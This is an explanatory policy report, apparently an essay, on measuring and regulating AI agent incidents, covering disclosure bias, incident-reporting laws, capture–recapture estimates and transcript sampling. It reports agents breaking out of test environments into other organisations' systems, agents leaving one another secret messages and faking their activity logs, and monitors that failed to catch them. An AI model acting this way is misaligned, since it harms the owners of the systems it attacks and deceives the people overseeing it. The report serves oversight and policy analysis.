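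Better safeguards can also reduce the number of reported break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes a classifier that blocks an agent's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the agent aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. A blocked attempt does not become a break-in, so Anthropic could report fewer break-ins next year even if its models try just as often. To judge the models' behavior, readers would need the number of attempts, just as they would need to know how often human drivers had to catch driving software's mistakes to judge that software.

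### Why the counts cannot rank OpenAI and Anthropic

Suppose two invented developers publish every serious case they find and 30% of their cases overall. Their agents misbehave the same number of times, but one developer runs five times as many agents and searches its logs much more thoroughly:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 500 million | 100 million |
| Runs with misconduct | 100 | 100 |
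| True rate per million runs | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Share the developer finds | 80% | 20% |
| Cases found | 80 | 20 |
| Cases published (30% of those found) | 24 | 6 |
| Published cases per million runs | 0.048 | 0.060 |

Developer A publishes four times as many cases as Developer B, although its agents misbehave a fifth as often. Dividing by the number of runs ranks the two correctly, but makes B's rate look only 25% higher than A's when it is actually five times as high. If B had found 10% of its cases, it would have published three, and its published rate would have been lower than A's.

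METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR included every incident it found described in enough detail. The seven-to-one ratio therefore reflects how much each company had written about individual incidents and is not a valid comparison of their models.

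The companies also have to decide what counts as one case. Anthropic's four break-ins took place in seven runs, because four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target. The wiki episode involved thousands of posts. Counting runs or posts instead of episodes would give very different totals for the same events.

The number of runs helps only if misconduct was possible in them. Three sets of Claude runs show how much this matters. The last comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes:

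| Runs examined | Runs with a break-in or other unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search: 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search: 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| UK test of Mythos 5: 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The apparent rate falls by a factor of almost 3,000 between the first two rows because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which showed no sign of internet access. In the UK test, the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Nearly every run therefore gave the model an opportunity for misconduct.

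Of the three figures, the UK one is the best evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves when it has that opportunity, but with only 43 runs, its 95% interval is about 10% to 36%. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, and Anthropic argues that the behavior in its own four incidents is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That argument may not hold for other companies' models, since OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case was only researching medical spending.

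### What METR learned from Anthropic's unpublished examples

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against what people intend, is unlikely. To support this, Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment of a kind it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

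Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

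That makes the agreement less reassuring. A model that can't do much damage is safe even if its developer monitors it badly, but the next model may be able to do more. If METR had relied mainly on the monitoring, its conclusion would be more likely to hold for more capable models.

METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of a monitoring failure could help someone exploit it, but even a careful reader of the public version alone would have come away with too favorable a view of the monitoring.

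Reviewers with this kind of confidential access can correct a company's misleading selection of what to disclose, but only by using what the company has already written down. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could not search transcripts for incidents that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

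METR has much broader access for its separate investigation of the four break-ins. Under an agreement that Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. An investigator with this kind of access could estimate how many incidents the company has missed.

Suppose a company's search finds four incidents, an outside search of the same transcripts finds five, and two appear in both. The outside search found half of the company's four, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which would put the total at about ten. Together the searches found seven, so roughly three remain unfound. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all incidents are equally easy to find. If both searches use similar AI models and miss the same subtle cases, the true total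 will be higher.

Outside evaluators who get more access to a company may also have to keep more of their evidence secret. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR had high access but could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

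Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on that evidence, much as they had to trust NHTSA's figure for Autosteer until the counts came out. METR at least tells them which conclusions depend on evidence they can't see.

### For and against voluntary disclosure

Without voluntary disclosure there would be almost no public record of these incidents. Fortune (2026) notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose episodes like the one on the wiki, though EU law may have. Anthropic disclosed an eight-month-old break-in that outsiders had not reported, and released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check its analysis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, lists further admissions that a company would be unlikely to make for publicity, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored.

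Anthropic also used disclosure to correct itself publicly. In July it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite plenty of evidence against it, and that the July claim had been too strong. Readers who saw only the July account would have blamed the test setup more than the model.

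The argument against relying on voluntary disclosure is that the company decides what to include. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki episode similar to misalignment it had already described. It also said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behavior, and it promised a framework.

Leaving out repeats is reasonable if the aim is to warn people that a hazard exists, but a list with only the first example of each type of misconduct doesn't show how often each type happens. An agent could make the same mistake a thousand times and appear in the list once. Anthropic's October report, which groups examples into four categories, has the same limitation.

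The company also chooses when to disclose incidents. Calcalist reported that OpenAI did not immediately say why it had waited for the outside report before discussing the wiki. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and Fortune reported that it refused to answer. Later that month, METR's president said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had actually observed AI systems doing.

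The risk of looking worse than a competitor that reports less can also discourage disclosure, and METR's collection includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic has promised clear criteria for what it reports and when, which would make its counts easier to compare from year to year. Comparing them with OpenAI's would require both companies to use the same criteria and someone to test how many known incidents each company's search can find.

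## Incident-reporting laws for AI models and what they leave unmeasured

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised criteria for what they disclose, but some governments have already written their own. The EU's AI Act has required incident reports on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, California's SB 53 has required them since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them from January 2027. The state laws don't cover most of the agent incidents of 2026. None of the three laws makes developers report how much people use their models, so nobody could calculate an incident rate from the reports.

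### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or have started to. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
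- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an AI-run cyberattack, on a scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

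The report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It need not include the model version or the number of times the developer had run the model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to.

According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law mainly in its deadline. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer in New York therefore can't delay the deadline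 by putting off a formal decision.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider of such a model must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

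A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, spells out how to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause, which is far more than California requires. Signatories must also monitor the media, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving their models. Consumer Reports wanted a similar duty for carmakers, so that a company could not benefit from failing to look for incidents.

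| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code | Crash-reporting order (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Injury, death, mass harm, or deception showing increased catastrophic risk | The same | Death or other serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | For Level 2 cars, a death, hospital visit, airbag deployment or collision with a vulnerable road user |
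| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 5 days from notice |
| Exposure data | None | None | None | None |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | None required | Monthly spreadsheets, partly redacted |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million |

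For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU penalty is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum of $1 million for one unreported incident. California's penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under the law if they don't.

### Whether the 2026 break-ins were reportable

Arnold and Llerena applied the states' definition to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The break-in injured nobody, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill rather than to provoke an escape. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI and hadn't just used every available means to solve the task. An increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition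 to meet, because the damage was limited.

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, was more definite. He told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The American Enterprise Institute commentary *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* reached the same conclusion for all three states.

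Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation showing that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is much closer to deceiving a developer than getting around a restriction is. Snow spoke before this evidence was public, so his statement is a weak guide to how the deception condition applies now. The condition on catastrophic risk would still be a serious obstacle. A developer also has to interpret these conditions before deciding whether to report, when it may know less than METR did in August.

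The states' definition would not cover the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, because the agent that retrieved the non-public files injured nobody and there is no public evidence that it tried to deceive OpenAI. The EU's code is more likely to apply, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But it is debatable whether a breach of files about medical spending is serious enough, and the Act covers models on the EU market, which may not include a model that a company uses only internally.

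Suppose each law had been in force and had covered the breach, with the deadline running from 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had recorded it:

| Law | Would it cover the breach? | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Probably not | 15 August |
| EU AI Act and code | Possibly | 17 August |
| SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August |

All three deadlines would have passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. But a report to authorities in California, New York or the EU would not by itself have alerted the Australians to the vulnerability in their server. None of these reporting duties requires a developer to warn the owner of a computer its model broke into, unless someone's life is in danger and the owner is the appropriate authority. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share information with non-EU countries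 that have signed confidentiality agreements. A simpler rule would require the developer to warn the victim directly.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. A spokesperson for the emergency services office defended the narrower law, saying lawmakers had not meant it to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for ordinary break-ins, in which criminals steal customer data from an AI company, but an attack by the company's own agents on someone else is a different type of event.

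### What the laws have produced so far

As of early December 2026, neither California nor New York had published an official summary of incidents. California's emergency services office is not required to produce its first until 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services will publish its first yearly report in 2028 (PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*).

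The public will not see the individual reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and New York exempts those that its office passes to other agencies, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The yearly summaries will contain only anonymised totals. If California's first summary shows no incidents, it could mean that none met the threshold, that developers failed to notice incidents that did, or that they noticed them and did not report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

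Outsiders can more easily check whether companies comply with some of the law's other duties. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to. Anyone can check a company's website for a risk assessment, but outsiders can't tell that an incident report is missing unless they already know about the incident.

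Congress may replace the state laws. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted another that would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). OpenAI has proposed copying the states' laws into federal law and then pre-empting the states, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism". If Congress did this without changing the definition of an incident, the present gap would extend to the whole country and no state could close it.

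California's Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules in September after alarm over rogue AI incidents, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The resulting recommendations, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include broader incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, but they are not yet law. In the same announcement, the Governor complained that the federal government had created no meaningful AI oversight, so the state laws still had no federal replacement on 18 November.

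### Incident databases built from the news

Until official summaries appear, researchers counting incidents mostly use public databases. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, lets anyone submit a report, usually a news article, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find and group news stories. The monitor covers more articles than the database but involves less human judgement, and both depend heavily on what journalists choose to write about.

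Journalists choose stories that are new, alarming or easy to explain. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police made national news because it concerned an unsolved murder. If an agent had sent an equally false message through a plumber's contact form, the behavior would have been the same, but newspapers probably would not have covered it. Editors also lose interest in familiar failures, so a type of incident can disappear from the news while becoming more common.

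The dates can mislead too. Most of the cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October happened in May or June. Charting them by publication date would suggest that misconduct surged in the autumn, when in fact disclosure had increased. Charting them by event date would fix this, but it would make the most recent months look safe because nobody had disclosed their incidents yet.

The databases are still very useful for finding past failures to test new agents against, but it is misleading to treat the number of entries as evidence of a trend or as a ranking of companies.

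### Estimating how many incidents nobody found

The overlap between two searches of a company's transcripts can indicate how many incidents both missed, and the same method works on lists from different sources. It is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

If two sources find a and b incidents and share m of them, the estimated total is

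N = a × b / m.

Suppose one source finds 60 incidents, another finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so an estimated 112 are on neither. With only 12 matches, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 140 to 350, and that accounts only for chance.

News-based databases are neither independent nor equally likely to find every incident, as the method requires, because they all tend to pick up the famous cases. In this invented example, the true total is 300 incidents, of which 50 are famous:

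| | Famous | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Found by the first source | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Found by the second source | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by both | 24 | 1 | 25 |

The sources again find 60 and 40 incidents, but now 25 appear on both lists. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 25 = 96. Since the lists contain 75 different incidents, a researcher would conclude that only about 21 were missing, when the true number is 225. The overlap is large because both sources draw on the same news coverage, not because the lists are nearly complete.

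Separating famous cases from obscure ones helps in principle. For the famous cases, 40 × 30 / 24 gives exactly 50. For the obscure ones, 20 × 10 / 1 gives 200, which is much closer to 250, but that estimate depends on a single match. With two matches it would be 100, and with none the formula would give no estimate.

The estimate will instead be too high if one source specialises in chatbots and the other in agents, because they will share few incidents. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If a researcher in the first example missed 4 of the 12 matches because the two lists described the events differently, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

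A better pair of sources would record incidents found in different ways. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Website owners' security logs and developers' transcripts could therefore serve as two largely independent lists, although both would tend to miss an agent that hid its activity well.

Someone would need to see both lists in enough detail to match the events. The public can't do this under SB 53, because it sees only an anonymised total, which can't be matched to a list of named incidents. The emergency services office could do it privately, since it receives both the developers' reports and those the public submits through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. However, the law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it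 to review the public's, so the public's reports may go unread and unmatched. The present threshold would also leave very few incidents to match.

### What to divide by

Even a complete count would not show whether models were becoming safer, because use is growing so quickly. For cars, miles are an obvious measure of exposure. AI models have no equally natural unit, and the choice can reverse a trend. In this invented example, a developer's agents take on longer jobs in the second year:

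| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Tasks | 10 million | 12 million |
| Agent-hours | 5 million | 24 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The rate of incidents per task rises by 150%, while the rate per hour falls by 38%. The rate per task is more useful to someone deciding whether to give an agent a job, while the hourly rate shows that the agents went longer between incidents. The owner of a server that agents might attack would care more about the total number of incidents, which tripled.

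Conversations are easy to count and suit chatbots reasonably well as a unit, but they range from a single request for a recipe to exchanges that last for months. The delusional spirals in Moore and colleagues' chat logs developed over thousands of messages. If users started opening a new chat for every question, the rate of harm per conversation would fall even if nothing else changed. Counting messages avoids this problem but gives more weight to users who send more of them.

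Tasks have unclear boundaries. A user can ask an agent to fix one bug or to look after a whole codebase for a week, and each could count as a single task. A developer could lower its incident rate by counting every step as a separate task.

Agent-hours account for how long an agent runs, but they depend on hardware speed. If faster chips let an agent do the same work in half the time, its incidents per hour double. A job split among 100 copies for one hour uses 100 agent-hours. An agent that waits all night for a file to download uses several agent-hours while doing nothing dangerous.

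For agents, the most informative measure of exposure would be the number of runs in which the agent could cause harm, such as those with live internet access or the user's passwords. Counting only those runs would avoid artificial drops like the one in Anthropic's apparent rate of break-ins. Grouping runs by type of access would do for agents roughly what grouping miles by type of road did for Tesla's figures.

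No single unit is good enough, so developers should publish several and keep their definitions the same from year to year. They should also separate the figures by model version. Suppose an old model has 10 incidents in 9 million tasks and its replacement has 5 in its first million. The combined rate of 1.5 per million tasks hides that the new model's rate is 5.0 and the old one's is 1.1. Regulators would see the difference in time to act on it if incident reports named the version and developers published each version's usage every month.

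Developers may object that monthly usage by version would show competitors how fast customers are switching to a new model. The concern is valid, but a developer could reduce the problem by giving the regulator exact figures immediately and publishing them six months later, or by publishing rounded figures. Even figures rounded to the nearest 10 million tasks are precise enough to reveal a tenfold difference in incident rates. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, which must also interest its competitors.

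### Letting outsiders read a random sample

Usage figures supply the denominator of an incident rate, but the numerator would still include only the incidents that somebody found. A random sample of transcripts can correct for this, because every run has a known chance of being selected, whether or not anyone noticed it.

Reading transcripts purely at random would be inefficient. Anthropic's first search found break-ins at a rate of 1 in 23,500 runs, and at that rate someone who read 1,000 transcripts would have about a 4% chance of finding one. It would be better to have an automated monitor sort the runs first, and then to sample from both the runs it flagged and those it didn't.

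Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a developer's 10 million runs. Outside reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged transcripts and confirm misconduct in 100, which suggests about 1,000 cases among all the flagged runs. They also read 10,000 of the 9.99 million unflagged transcripts and find no misconduct. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 of the unflagged runs could contain misconduct, or about 3,000 cases. The total could therefore be from about 1,000 to 4,000.

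Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the runs the monitor did not flag. Reading all 10,000 flagged runs would hardly narrow the range, though most companies would concentrate their reviewers there. Reading 100,000 unflagged transcripts and finding no cases would cut the possible hidden cases to about 300.

A large developer can afford this review. At 15 minutes each, reading 11,000 transcripts takes 2,750 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. Reading 100,000 more would take another 25,000 hours, and the transcript of a long agent run could take much more than 15 minutes. AI reviewers would be far cheaper, but they may miss the same problems the monitor misses.

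Outsiders must also choose the sample themselves. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behavior as early as May, according to Mission Local. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. They could still learn a great deal about what the agents did in those 18 days, but not how often such things happen, because the company had picked the period.

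California may soon have people who could do this work. Newsom has told state agencies to speed up carrying out two new laws, one setting up independent organisations to verify AI systems and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. If the state makes outside oversight mandatory, as the November recommendations propose, it could require auditors to draw random samples as well as review a developer's written procedures.

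Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing names doesn't always stop a reader from recognising them. Reviewers could work on the developer's computers, see transcripts with personal details removed, and take away only counts. But some business customers' contracts forbid the developer to keep their data, so the sample would exclude those customers and might miss the agents with the most access to valuable systems.

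This objection is much weaker for a developer's internal runs, which generally contain no customer conversations. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins both happened during a developer's own testing or research, as did the four involving Claude. Regulators could start by sampling internal runs and learn how well sampling works before anyone has to read a customer's messages.

### Who else can report

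Users, employees and outside researchers sometimes notice what a developer's monitors miss. SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers from retaliation for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovered a break-in would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The narrow definition of an incident also limits the protection, because failing to report the Medicare breach would probably not have violated SB 53.

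Outside researchers get no comparable protection. Those who test a model by trying to make it misbehave risk losing their accounts for breaking the terms of service. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a central body to pass reports on to every developer affected. If the form included the model version, complaints would also be much easier to match with usage figures. Companies might reasonably fear that people who misuse a model could later claim to be researchers, so a safe harbor would need rules on what testers may do and how soon they must report it.

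### Wider reporting and its costs

Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover incidents that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety measures, even if nobody has been harmed. The break-ins of 2026 would qualify. They argue that reports are meant to produce information, so a developer's duty to file one shouldn't depend on proof of deception or increased catastrophic risk.

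This rule works well for discovering hazards but poorly for measuring trends. By the fiftieth time an agent escapes from a test, the escape is no longer unexpected. Arnold and Llerena accept that some types of event will become less important to report once people understand them, and they would let regulators adjust the rules. Reports could then become less frequent even as escapes became more frequent. Regulators could avoid this by requiring full reports only for new types of incident and a simple count of the familiar ones.

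To limit the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report after the developer has dealt with the incident. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that a company's reputation doesn't suffer because it looks hard for problems. But if the regulator also receives only combined figures, it can't match incidents between sources or work out rates for each model. It would be better to give the regulator the details and leave out names only in the published version.

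They also warn that if a reporting duty depends on what a company's risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a less thorough one. SB 53 has a version of this weakness. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law requires each company to explain its approach to these risks but lets it decide how thorough the assessment should be.

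In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the decision to start with a modest law. They argue that acting too early could lock in bad rules and that the first task is to produce evidence for better ones. They also conclude that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Usage figures would be an easy place to start, since developers already count usage to bill their customers.

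Trade secrets need not prevent any of this. When a developer redacts a safety document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. Tesla withholds crash narratives without giving the public such an explanation for each one. California could apply SB 53's redaction rule to incident reports, so that an auditor or a court could later read what the developer left out.
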